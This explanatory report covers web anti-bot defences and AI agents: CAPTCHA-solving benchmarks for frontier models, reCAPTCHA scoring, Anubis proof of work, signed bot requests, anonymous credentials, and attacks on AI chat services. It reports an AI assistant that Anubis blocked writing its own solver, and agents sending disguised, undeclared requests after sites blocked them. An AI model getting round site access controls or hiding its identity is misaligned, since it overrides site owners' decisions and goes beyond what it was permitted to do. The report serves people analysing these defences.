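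| Model | Standard puzzles | Harder versions | Standard puzzles, with the way of solving also checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 37% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen-Max | 9% | 0% | 3% |

The three best models typed distorted text without error. They did worst at clicking small icons in a given order, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56% and the other two scored less than 30%.

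In the last column, a correct answer counted only if the clicks and drags leading to it also looked plausible, and scores fell sharply. A site could use such checks to keep agents out for a while, but their usefulness depends on how often they reject people, who also drag sliders jerkily and click off-centre, especially if they are using a phone or have a tremor.

Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, tested reCAPTCHA v2 on live websites. Their program ran on an ordinary laptop and combined two free image-recognition models, with no training on CAPTCHA pictures. It passed 463 of 500 sessions (92.6%), and half of the successful sessions took under a minute. The two models solved only 58% and 44% of single puzzles in an offline test, but the live pass rate was higher because reCAPTCHA lets visitors try again after a failure and Google accepts some answers that the researchers' strict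 marking counted as wrong. If each attempt has a 43.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.565⁵, or about 94%.

They also tested Claude Sonnet 5, a general model, offline. It solved 95.5% of the puzzles made of nine separate pictures, which took 38 seconds on average and cost about 15 cents each. It solved 50.5% of those that cut one photograph into 16 squares, which took 84 seconds on average and cost about 27 cents each. A reCAPTCHA session expires after roughly two minutes. In a small live trial, every failure came from running out of time, which is likely to become less of an obstacle as models get faster.

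Other 2026 results are lower, mostly because the puzzles were stranger or the models older. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 57% and Gemini 3 Flash 60%, while special training raised an open model's score from 39% to 84%. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) reached 47% on the Open CaptchaWorld puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *DarKnight* (2026), even Claude Opus 5 scored below 50% on the heavily distorted CAPTCHAs that dark-web sites use. Developers have released stronger models since most of these tests, so the scores probably understate what agents could do by the end of 2026.

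An attacker who wants to flood a site would not choose a frontier model, because a million passes at 15 cents each would cost $150,000. The commercial solving services that Ousat and colleagues tested charge between 10 cents and $5 per thousand, so a million would cost at most $5,000. All seven services passed reCAPTCHA v2 in all 100 trials.

### What a hidden score measures

The same seven services did much worse against reCAPTCHA v3. Three never reached the default threshold of 0.5, the best reached it 63% of the time, and the average was 23%. Version 3 scores the visit itself rather than setting a puzzle that a service could solve for its customer, and a visit from a solving service's machines has little history to raise its score.

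To find out which part of that history mattered, Ousat and colleagues ran the same AI agents on the same task in several browser set-ups, 20 times each. Version 3 rejected two of the agents every time, both in a private Chrome window and in a Chrome profile with a newly created Google account. It admitted them almost every time in a long-used profile with an established account. The score therefore depended mainly on the account's past and was a poor indication of who was using the browser at that moment.

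People who resemble the rejected agents, such as those who have just bought a computer, browse in private windows or avoid having a Google account, may also get a low score without learning why. Many sites then fall back on a version 2 picture puzzle, which gives both people and bots a chance to get in. Sivakorn and Gottlieb describe this fallback as the weakest link in the defence.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues got a different result in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026). They set up test websites behind various defences and visited them with 12 tools, from simple download programs to AI agents. Ordinary browser-automation programs passed reCAPTCHA v3 without an established account. The two studies' results may differ because of the threshold or the network. The programs that Fayolle and colleagues ran on their own machines used a university's addresses, which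 have a good reputation. The researchers believe this is why one of Cloudflare's bot filters ignored even the simplest tools.

Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence in the study when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every agent left traces that set it apart from the human visitors, so the defences could have done better. Some agents' "stealth" modes made them easier to detect, because the altered browser details contradicted one another. However, all the human visits came from two laptops. Real visitors use thousands of combinations of devices and settings, so a filter based on such traces would probably mistake some people for agents.

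### What CAPTCHAs cost people

Even a half-minute puzzle takes up a lot of time over millions of visits. People in the 2023 study took about 27% longer, on average, when a CAPTCHA interrupted another task than when they had come to solve CAPTCHAs. Solving time also rose by about 0.09 seconds per year of age, a difference of 4.5 seconds between a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old. The true age gap may be wider, because only 58 of the 1,400 participants were 60 or over, and the participants, who earn money from online tasks, are presumably quicker than most people.

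Some people leave rather than solve a CAPTCHA. In the follow-up, 174 of the 574 people who started did not finish, and those filling in account forms were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had knowingly signed up for CAPTCHAs. This 30% dropout rate doesn't predict how many customers a shop would lose, because the participants faced ten puzzles in a row for a small payment, while a customer faces one and wants to reach the page behind it.

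In *Dazed & Confused*, another team with some of the same members (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) followed more than 3,600 real users of reCAPTCHA v2 over 13 months. People got better at the tick box with practice, but the researchers concluded that sites should stop using reCAPTCHA v2 and similar tests.

Picture puzzles shut out blind people, so services offer audio versions, but programs can solve those too. Plesner and colleagues cite an early attack that succeeded up to 71% of the time, and say that reCAPTCHA therefore limits how many audio puzzles a user can solve. This limit also restricts people who cannot use the pictures. Harder puzzles hinder people too, and their accuracy fell from 81% to 71% on hCaptcha's difficult setting.

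Hidden scoring saves people time but reduces their privacy, because the service has to collect details of the browser and the visitor's behaviour, and Google can connect these with an account. Visitors who hide such details tend to get more puzzles. Searles and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that people using Tor, a network that conceals a visitor's address, get more CAPTCHAs and harder ones. Anonymous tokens, which the next section covers, are meant to spare people both the puzzles and the tracking.

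### Proof of work: how Anubis does it

Proof of work doesn't require visitors to solve a puzzle themselves or rely on a record of their past activity. Anubis, a free program that site owners put in front of their websites, applies it to web traffic. Many sites adopted Anubis in 2025 to hold off crawlers.

Anubis relies on a hash function, SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). The same text always gives the same result, but the smallest change to the text gives a completely different one, so nobody can work backwards from a desired result. The test has four steps:

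1. The site sends the browser a challenge, which is a string of characters.
2. A script in the browser adds a number to the end of the string and computes the hash.
3. If the hash doesn't begin with four zeros, the script tries another number.
4. When it finds one that works, it sends the number back. The site checks it with a single hash and gives the browser a cookie that serves as a pass for a week.

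Each digit has 16 possible values, so the chance that the first four are all zero is 1 in 16⁴, or 1 in 65,536. The browser therefore needs 65,536 attempts on average. The chance of needing more than *n* attempts is (1 − 1/65,536)ⁿ, so about 37% of visitors need more than the average, and about 5% need more than three times the average.

The idea is that one visitor will hardly notice this work, while a crawler that visits huge numbers of pages will find it expensive. Ormandy, in *Anubis* (2025), checked whether it would. Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher, had found that Anubis blocked his access to the Linux kernel's mailing-list archive because he wasn't using a desktop browser. He measured the speed of the small virtual machine that Google's cloud service offers free of charge, and found that it could compute about 2²¹ hashes per second, enough for 2²¹ / 2¹⁶ = 32 passes. He didn't know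 how many sites used Anubis, so he took the 11,508 people who had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in. The time needed to get a pass for every one of those sites is

11,508 × 2¹⁶ / 2²¹ ≈ 360 seconds

or six minutes. Since each pass lasts a week, the machine would be idle for more than 99.9% of the time. Ormandy estimated that the computing would not cost even one cent a month until several million sites had installed Anubis.

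The result would hardly change even if a crawler using thousands of household addresses did not keep its passes and so had to solve the puzzle far more often. If the crawlers had needed a new pass for each of the 648,861 requests that the Chapel Hill catalogue received on 4 December 2024, Ormandy's free machine, at 32 passes per second, could have produced them all in about five and a half hours.

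Making the puzzle harder doesn't help much either, because a visitor's browser is slower at it than a purpose-written program. Zakaria, in *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (2026), assumes 500,000 hashes per second in a browser and 50 million in such a program. At those rates, the average times are:

| Zeros required | Average attempts | Browser | Purpose-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.13 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
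| 5 | 1,048,576 | 2 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 34 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

If the proof of work required six zeros, a reader would wait half a minute for a page, but a crawler could still collect three passes a second on one machine.

Proof of work is no better than a strict rate limit against a determined botnet. Holding 100,000 hijacked devices to 5,000 requests per second would require 20 seconds of computing per request, for legitimate visitors too. Anubis requires the work only once a week and doesn't limit later requests.

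### Why sites report that it works

Sites that installed Anubis have seen large effects, even though by this arithmetic it should achieve almost nothing. Duke University Libraries began using it in June 2025. People normally send the library's book catalogue about one request per second, and the catalogue had stopped working when bots pushed the rate above 40 per second. The library's websites responded much faster with Anubis.

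A forum discussion of *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, an article about two open-access book services, includes a similar report. The staff of Journal.fi and Edition.fi, two Finnish publishing platforms, saw traffic fall by 60% to 70% within a few months of installing Anubis. They received no reports of blocked visitors, although blocked readers don't always complain.

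According to Duke, Anubis works because it requires the client to run a small script, which bots usually cannot do. Many crawlers are simple programs that download the text of a page and ignore any scripts, because this takes much less computing power than running a full browser. These crawlers never start the puzzle, so its difficulty hardly matters. They receive Anubis's short test page instead of the catalogue, and the server doesn't have to run the search.

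The experiment by Fayolle and colleagues supports this. Anubis stopped all three simple download programs but none of the browser-automation programs or AI agents. The puzzle may not be the only reason it stopped the download programs, since Anubis also looks at the name a client gives, and all three gave their real names.

So Ormandy's calculation and Duke's experience are compatible, because he calculated the cost for a crawler that solves the puzzle, and most of Duke's crawlers didn't attempt it. Anubis blocks bots that don't solve its puzzle, but passing it is no evidence that a visitor is human.

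How much bot traffic remains depends on the site. The forum post that opened the discussion says automated traffic makes up 60% to 80% of web requests. If bots made 80% of the requests on the Finnish platforms and Anubis removed 65% of all requests, then 15 of every remaining 35 would still come from bots. If bots made 65%, almost none would. The report gives only the total drop in requests, so either is possible.

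### How long the advantage lasts

Crawler developers have little reason to deal with Anubis while few sites use it, but their incentive grows as more sites install it. Jonathan Corbet of the Linux news site LWN gave this as one reason for not adopting such a system. He expected scraper developers to simply add code to solve the challenges once they got in the way.

*Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense* reports that by August 2025 some crawlers were getting through Anubis at Codeberg, a Berlin-based community that hosts software projects, and were slowing the site badly. Codeberg had found Anubis effective until then. Codeberg traced some of the bots to networks operated by the Chinese technology company Huawei.

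Other crawlers did not adapt as quickly. In November 2025, Brucker wrote in *More attacks by dump AI-bots* that Anubis was still greatly reducing the load on his server. He called it an arms race and expected crawlers to add a solver once enough sites used Anubis. It is still a reasonable short-term measure for a site owner who needs relief quickly, provided that someone keeps watching the traffic.

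Getting past Anubis has since become easier. In July 2026, the programmer Farid Zakaria asked an AI assistant to read a discussion on the Linux mailing lists as background for some code he was writing. Anubis blocked the assistant, so it wrote a program that solved the challenge and fetched the pages. This is a single case, but it matters because the main burden Anubis placed on crawlers was the developer time needed to adapt to it, and an AI assistant can now do that work.

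Zakaria was also a legitimate reader. His assistant was requesting a few pages for one person, not the kind of load Anubis is meant to prevent. If the assistant had not found a way through, Anubis would have blocked a harmless bot working for a human, while a bulk crawler with a solver could still have got through.

### Whom Anubis keeps waiting or shuts out

Most people get past Anubis quickly. Zakaria estimates that it feels like one to five seconds, which includes loading the page twice. If the world's browsers solved ten million challenges a day at two seconds each, people would spend about 230 years waiting every year. The ten million is a guess, but Zakaria's comparison between people and crawlers doesn't depend on it. A crawler's operator can spread the cost of a solver over millions of pages, while every reader has to wait separately on each new site. The wait is longest on slow devices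 such as old phones.

People can't pass at all if their software doesn't run scripts, as with text-only browsers and feed readers (programs that collect new articles from many sites). Zakaria adds screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, but most of these work with an ordinary browser that can run the script. Andy (2025) reports in *Anubis for Debian Server?* that SourceHut, another host for software projects, tried Anubis and then switched to a tool that works with scripts turned off.

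Sites also have to decide which bots to let through. OAPEN, the open-access library discussed in the forum, keeps a list of scholarly indexes, search engines and research tools that may skip the test. For the Finnish platforms, filtering also complicated visitor statistics. Some funders ask journals how many visitors they have, and a journal whose traffic has fallen by two thirds must explain that the missing visitors were probably bots. Its figures are also no longer comparable with those of journals that don't filter.

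Duke tells readers that they are more likely to be blocked if they are off the university's network, use an older browser, or have turned off scripts or cookies. The message they see links to a contact form, and library staff usually reply within five business days.

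## Signed requests: letting AI agents identify themselves

A CAPTCHA that works as intended blocks an AI agent booking a theatre ticket for a customer, and the theatre loses a sale. The same CAPTCHA lets in a ticket tout who solves the puzzle by hand. As Cloudflare puts it, "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". A July 2025 presentation on reCAPTCHA to the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards) described agents as "guilty by association", because anti-abuse systems are designed to detect automation and agents are automated.

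A site can identify who sent a request and apply a rule for that sender. Older ways of identifying senders are unreliable because anyone can copy a user-agent string, and cloud providers rent the same IP addresses to one customer after another. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, uses a cryptographic signature to identify the sender.

### How a site checks a signature

The operator of a bot creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which lets anyone check them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current draft of the standard, set out the procedure. Suppose an invented company named Errand runs the booking agent:

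1. Errand publishes its public key in a file at a fixed location on its own website.
2. Before the agent requests a page from the theatre, it writes a short text with the theatre's domain name, the location of Errand's key file, the time and an expiry time. It signs this text with the private key.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which hold the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the location of the key file.
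4. The theatre's server, or a protection company in front of it, fetches the key file unless it already has a recent copy, and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the theatre applies its policy for Errand.

The theatre might let Errand's agents search and buy, let a search engine read the listings but not the booking pages, and refuse a company that collects AI training data. These rules still work when Errand moves to another cloud provider, because the signature doesn't depend on Errand's internet address.

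A signature protects only the parts of a request it covers, which must include at least the site's domain name. If it covers only the domain name, anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry time of at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). An agent can also sign the address of the exact page it wants, but the signature doesn't cover the body of the request unless the agent adds a digest of it. Most bots only fetch pages and send no body, but a booking agent does send one, which would probably include the number of tickets.

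Checking signatures also creates opportunities for denial-of-service attacks, because the server has to fetch a file from a location that an unknown client chose. An attacker could name a server that answers slowly, or name a victim's website in requests to thousands of other sites, which would then contact the victim. Meunier and Major tell sites to limit the size and duration of these fetches and to combine simultaneous ones. They also forbid sites from discarding a stored key just because a fetch failed. Otherwise, an attacker who took Errand's key file offline could stop sites everywhere from recognising its agents.

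None of this helps against a network-layer flood, which fills the link before the server reads any headers.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with one of Errand's private keys signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't prove good conduct, because a botnet's operator can also register a domain, publish a key there and sign every request in a flood. If sites block that domain, the operator can register another for a few dollars. Meunier and Major accept this limit and write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

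Signatures are much better for allowlists than for blocklists. On an allowlist, a new name starts with no privileges, so an attacker gains nothing by changing names, and an operator with a good record has privileges to lose.

A signature also doesn't prove that a person asked for the ticket, or even that an AI model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* points out that a scripted program can use an authenticated agent's identity too. Authenticating end users and rating bots are both outside the scope of the IETF working group, according to the charter on its *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page.

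A site can't infer anything from a missing signature, because most requests from both people and bots are unsigned. If the site can't fetch the key, the draft advises it to treat the request as unverified rather than invalid, and to fall back on its other checks.

An operator's identity can also be too coarse for a rate limit. Suppose the theatre allows Errand 20 requests per second, and one customer uses the agent to check every seat at that rate. Errand's other customers are then locked out. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking the rest. The site still has to trust the operator to assign these IDs honestly, since Errand could give one heavy user a hundred of them.

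*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends three checks on every consequential request. The service checks the operator's signature, then whether the person's permission covers this action, and then its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer. The last check matters most when an agent works inside the customer's own browser, because its requests may look like those of an ordinary logged-in customer.

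### The state of the standard and who signs

The IETF chartered a working group for Web Bot Auth in October 2025. The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for agreeing terms between sites and agents, also records the adoption. The draft is now the group's working text, but the group can still change it, and it is not yet a finished standard. The work is late, since the group had planned to submit a specification for approval in April 2026.

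Companies started signing requests before the standard was ready. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Six agents explicitly used browser-like user-agent strings and household or local IP addresses, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

Other large companies have since started signing requests. Amazon signs browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. Google began signing some requests in 2026, but it describes this as experimental and advises sites to keep checking addresses and user-agent strings as well, according to documentation quoted by Search Engine Journal. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of the bot-detection company DataDome noticed signatures from Meta's personal agent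 Muse from about 12 October. Meta had not announced them, and Segura saw them on relatively few requests.

A site that accepted only signed requests from agents at the end of 2026 would therefore refuse many legitimate requests, including some from companies that sign others. Signing seems more immediately useful for payments, because a shop has a stronger reason to identify who placed an order than who viewed a page. Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard built schemes for agent purchases on the same foundation in October 2025.

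Agents also have a reason not to identify themselves, because a site that recognises an agent can show it different content. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), a paper on this practice, says that declaring themselves is a liability for agents until they can prove what they are. Proof would stop impostors from using an agent's name, but it would also make the site more certain that it was dealing with an agent.

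### Is a user's agent a crawler?

Cloudflare and the AI search company Perplexity argued publicly over undeclared requests in August 2025. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine listed, forbidden all bots in their robots.txt files, and asked Perplexity's service about the sites. The service gave detailed answers about their contents.

According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac came from other IP addresses. Cloudflare estimated three to six million such requests a day across its network, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared bots. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic.

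Perplexity replied that its assistant is not a crawler. A crawler collects pages in bulk and stores them, whereas the assistant fetches a page to answer a question a user has just asked. On this view, the assistant stands in for the user's browser, and nobody expects a browser to obey robots.txt. Perplexity also disputed the evidence, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud, for Perplexity's, and that Perplexity used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

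Cloudflare held that site owners may decide which automated programs to admit, and that a company whose bot is refused should not disguise the bot and try again. In its view, this applies even when a user prompted the request.

Perplexity's distinction makes sense for server load. An agent that fetches one page per question behaves more like a reader than like the crawlers that overwhelmed the Chapel Hill catalogue, although an agent that opens fifty pages to answer one question is somewhere in between. The agent is closer to a crawler in its effect on a publisher's income, because the user gets the answer without visiting the page or seeing its advertisements. Much of the disagreement comes from using one file, robots.txt, to deal with both load and income.

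The distinction doesn't justify disguising requests, though. An agent can give its name and still ignore robots.txt on the grounds that a user sent it, and the site can then decide whether to serve it. If Perplexity sent the disguised requests, it took that decision away from the site.

Signatures would have settled only part of the argument. Perplexity could not have denied sending a request it had signed, but nobody could have told from an unsigned request that looked like Chrome who had sent it.

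Later that month, Cloudflare announced a separate category for agents that generally act for an end user instead of one company. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, these "signed agents" must sign their requests and follow Cloudflare's policy. Cloudflare thus distinguishes agents from crawlers, but only when the agents identify themselves. In November 2026, a position paper by Cloudflare's Bryan Becker went further. Rijo quotes its principle that the relationship between users and sites should hold whether or not an agent stands between them. Becker wants the agent and its operator to be accountable as well as the user, "because an Agent can do what no User could".

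### Privacy Pass: vouching without naming

Web Bot Auth lets every site see which company's bot is visiting, and its draft warns against tying a key to an individual person. Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, reveals less because it shows that an issuer the site trusts has vouched for the client, but not who the client is.

Before vouching for a client, the issuer needs a reason to trust it, such as a solved CAPTCHA or a hardware check showing that the client is a genuine phone. Apple has used hardware checks since 2022 to spare its customers CAPTCHAs.

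The client then obtains a token through a blind signature. One version uses RSA, a widely used signature method. The issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. The client picks a random serial number and turns it into a number *x*. To hide *x*, the client multiplies it by a value computed from another random number, *r*. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by *N*.

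- The client sends *x* · *r*ᵉ.
- The issuer raises this to the power *d*, which gives *x*ᵈ · *r*, and sends it back.
- The client divides by *r* and is left with *x*ᵈ, the issuer's signature on *x*.

To redeem the token, the client gives the site the serial number and *x*ᵈ. The site checks the signature with the public numbers and records the serial number so that nobody can use the token twice. The issuer has seen neither *x* nor *x*ᵈ, so it can't match the token to the client even if the site hands over its records. But it can still guess the client from timing if, for example, it signed only one token in the minute before the visit.

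Issuing each client a limited number of tokens creates a rate limit. If a client gets 50 tokens a day and each request uses one, it can make a total of 50 requests a day across all the sites that accept the tokens.

### One allowance per person

A person with ten phones might get ten allowances of Privacy Pass tokens. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that would show that its holder is one real person without revealing who. An issuer, such as a government office that checks passports, would give each person at most one. Sites could not link a holder's activities to one another or to the holder's identity, even with the issuer's help.

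One way to build a rate limit on such a credential starts with a secret number *k*, which the holder's device creates. The issuer certifies it without learning it. When the holder visits a site, the device calculates a tag from the secret, the site's name and the date:

tag = *F*(*k*, site, date)

*F* works like a hash function, so the tag doesn't reveal *k*. The device sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the tag comes from a validly certified secret but reveals nothing else about it. A second visit on the same day produces the same tag, so the site rejects the visit. The next day, or on another site, the tag is different, and nobody can link it to the first. To allow *L* requests a day, the device includes a counter from 1 to *L* in the calculation, which gives each person *L* different tags.

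As with a rate limit on addresses, an attacker with enough credentials could still flood a site. But credentials would be harder to collect than addresses, because a hijacked camera has an internet address but no personhood credential. If each credential allowed 20 requests a minute, an attacker with only 1,000 credentials would be limited to about 333 requests per second.

The limit also depends on how many issuers a site accepts. If it accepts five, and each issuer gives each person one credential, a person can have five allowances.

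### The same idea for bots

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies a similar method to bots. An organisation called an anchor checks a bot's operator against a published policy, which might require a registered company, ownership of a domain, or a payment of $100. The anchor then gives the bot an endorsement.

At each new site, the bot proves that it has a valid endorsement without revealing which one. A tag based on the site's name and the current period prevents the bot from using the same endorsement there twice in that period. After the proof, the bot receives a credential that it can use repeatedly, up to a limit the site sets. Each use of the credential takes far less computing than the first proof.

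The site can't tell apart bots under the same anchor, so it has to give them all the same limit. It can stop a bot that exceeds its limit, but it can't ban that bot by name or examine its record. If an anchor's bots keep causing trouble, the site can refuse the anchor, but that also blocks its well-behaved bots.

Rescorla and Barnes describe their proposal as a work in progress that has not had significant security analysis, but the IETF (2026) agenda for the working group's July meeting allotted it 40 minutes, the same as the signature draft. Collins (2026), in *Keeping the internet authentic*, reports that browser makers and Cloudflare are also developing a protocol to verify legitimate access by both people and AI agents.

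### Who decides which agents get in

Web Bot Auth met strong objections at the working group's meeting in November 2025. Several participants asked the group to define the problem before choosing a solution, and one of its chairs acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025).

Daniel Gillmor worried that sites and evasive bots would keep fighting as before, and that the only lasting effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* makes a related complaint about Cloudflare. An operator that wants Cloudflare's approval has to apply, follow its policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes it from the approved list when it sends little or no traffic. A two-person archive that crawls a few hundred sites once a year might never qualify.

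Defenders of Web Bot Auth can argue that the protocol requires only a domain and a key, not anyone's permission. Thibault Meunier told the meeting that one aim was to give bots fair access. A small operator on a rented server now inherits the reputation of whoever used its address before, while a signature would let it build its own. That is an improvement only if sites check that reputation. Many will probably rely on their protection company's default settings, so a handful of companies could still decide which agents are allowed in.

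Alissa Cooper questioned whether identity was the right thing to check, since sites mainly care how a bot behaves. She seems to be right about overload. The fixes for Rapid Reset counted cancelled requests or limited unfinished work, without identifying the sender. Identity is more useful when the first request already matters, as with a purchase, or when a crawler spreads its work over so many addresses that no single one shows a pattern.

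Gillmor also gave the example of a Consumer Reports bot that checks what price an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a better price. Samuel Schlesinger, who has since co-written the system on which Rescorla and Barnes build, found the example very compelling. Rescorla and Barnes's scheme would hide the magazine's name, but if the anchor endorses only bots, the shop still learns that the visitor is a bot and can show all bots the better price. An anchor that endorsed both people and bots would prevent this, but its endorsement would no longer show the site which visitors are automated.

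Some tokens require a device to prove that it is genuine, which an old phone or a home-built computer may be unable to do. Similarly, a person without identity papers may be unable to get a personhood credential. Sites can accept several issuers with different requirements and keep another way in for everyone else. But Rescorla and Barnes warn that the worst outcome for bots would be frequent demands for credentials from yet another anchor. This creates pressure to keep the number of anchors small, which gives each one more power.

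### Stolen and sold credentials

*AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, notes that people can make any number of indistinguishable copies of an agent's key. A thief with Errand's private key can do whatever sites allow Errand to do. The thief can also use up Errand's rate limit, which denies service to Errand's customers.

Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. Errand can remove the key from its file, but each site continues to accept the key until its stored copy expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. Short-lived signatures help if someone copies a signature, but a thief who has the key can sign new requests.

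People could also sell or rent out their personhood credentials. To limit the damage, each credential carries only one person's allowance, and once that is used up, the seller can't use the site until the next period. At 20 requests a minute, an attacker would need 15,000 credentials to keep a server busy at 5,000 requests per second. Renting them at $10 each (an invented price) would cost $150,000, while a solving service would charge at most $75 for 15,000 CAPTCHAs.

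Stealing credentials could be much cheaper. Malicious software on a phone might use the owner's credential without permission, and the owner might notice only when a site refused a request because the day's allowance was used up. A site could require a fingerprint or face scan before each use, but that would also stop the owner's own agent from working while the owner slept.

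## AI chat services: traffic floods and costly prompts

Attackers can overload an AI chat service with a flood of requests, as they would any website, or with fewer prompts that each take a lot of computing. The best-known incidents, at OpenAI in November 2023 and DeepSeek in January 2025, look like ordinary floods, but neither company disclosed enough to confirm this.

### ChatGPT, November 2023

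ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, failed repeatedly in November 2023. OpenAI's public incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), begins at 12:03 p.m. Pacific time on 8 November. Engineers installed a fix within 40 minutes, but the outages continued. At 7:49 p.m., OpenAI wrote that it was dealing with "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". It closed the incident about 25 hours after the first entry.

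OpenAI took nearly eight hours to mention an attack in public, perhaps because it had just announced several new products and demand for them could plausibly explain the outages. The Stack reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, first blamed the outages on interest "far outpacing our expectations". When ChatGPT launched a year earlier, OpenAI's engineers had made the opposite mistake and taken real users for a DDoS attack.

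Users saw a message that the platform was at capacity, Kelly reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT outages may be caused by targeted attack*. OpenAI told her that no user information had been compromised, but it didn't publish the size of the flood or say which part of the service failed. The attackers may have filled a network link, overloaded the login page or sent prompts for the models to answer, and each would need a different defence.

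A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility on the messaging service Telegram. Bloomberg could not verify the claim but reported that leading researchers linked the group to Russia (Insurance Journal, 2023). In October 2024, US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group. CBS News' *2 Sudanese brothers charged with running cyberattack-for-hire gang* lists ChatGPT among the alleged targets of 35,000 attacks in one year, for which customers paid $600 or less. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), investigators found no sign that Russian, Sudanese or other officials were involved. They said the brothers got their machines by defrauding cloud and hosting companies and moved quickly from one account to the next. If the charges are true, a few people with little money interrupted a service that about 100 million people used each week.

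### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 27 January 2025, a few days after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its R1 model, its app reached the top of Apple's download chart. That evening, China time, its service slowed down. Shortly after midnight, DeepSeek (2025) posted a notice on its status page about "large-scale malicious attacks". In the English version, the company said it was temporarily limiting registrations, while in the Chinese version it said only that registration might be busy and asked people to try again. Existing users could still log in. The company announced three fixes over the next few days and closed the incident on 8 February, almost twelve days after it began.

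DeepSeek changed its limit on registrations during the first day or so. Its website first announced a pause, then said that people could register but might have difficulty, according to CyberScoop's *DeepSeek AI claims services are facing ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* (2025). For a time, only people with a mainland Chinese mobile number could sign up, as Nairametrics (2025) reported. This shut out nearly everyone abroad who wanted to try DeepSeek. Registration problems continued on the Tuesday, according to TechTarget's *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service*.

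The phone rule is a filter similar to the personhood credentials described in the previous section. People have to show identification to buy a Chinese mobile number, so an attacker would struggle to collect thousands. But the rule would only have helped against attackers who were creating new accounts, not against a flood of packets or hostile accounts that already existed.

DeepSeek didn't say what kind of attack it faced or answer questions about the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. It also didn't say how much of the load came from the attack and how much from new users. Closing registration reduces both, so it is a sensible measure for an operator who can't tell them apart. For the same reason, the service's recovery doesn't show which one caused the trouble.

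### How often attackers target AI companies

The most widely quoted figure comes from Yoachimik and Pacheco, who write that in September 2025 Cloudflare saw month-on-month "spikes as high as 347%" in hostile web requests to a sample of leading generative AI services. A 347% rise means about four and a half times as much traffic. "As high as" suggests that this was the largest of several increases, and the report doesn't give the sample size or the volume before the rise. The spike could easily have come from a service that received very little attack traffic in August.

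Yoachimik and Pacheco connect the rise to public concern about AI that month, citing a British opinion poll and a legal review, but they offer no evidence about the attackers' motives. AI companies were not among the ten most attacked industries that quarter. Cloudflare's reports on 2026 give no separate figure for them, so it is unclear whether the increase lasted.

AI services failed more often in 2026, but the known causes were mostly ordinary technical faults. On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down at about the same time, which Walker (2026) called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue, while SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. None of these explanations mentioned an attack, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026)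 reported that public information did not establish a common cause.

The analytics company Ookla studied 471 days of complaints to Downdetector, a site where people report that a service isn't working. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives the results for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Days on which one of them had a serious disruption rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

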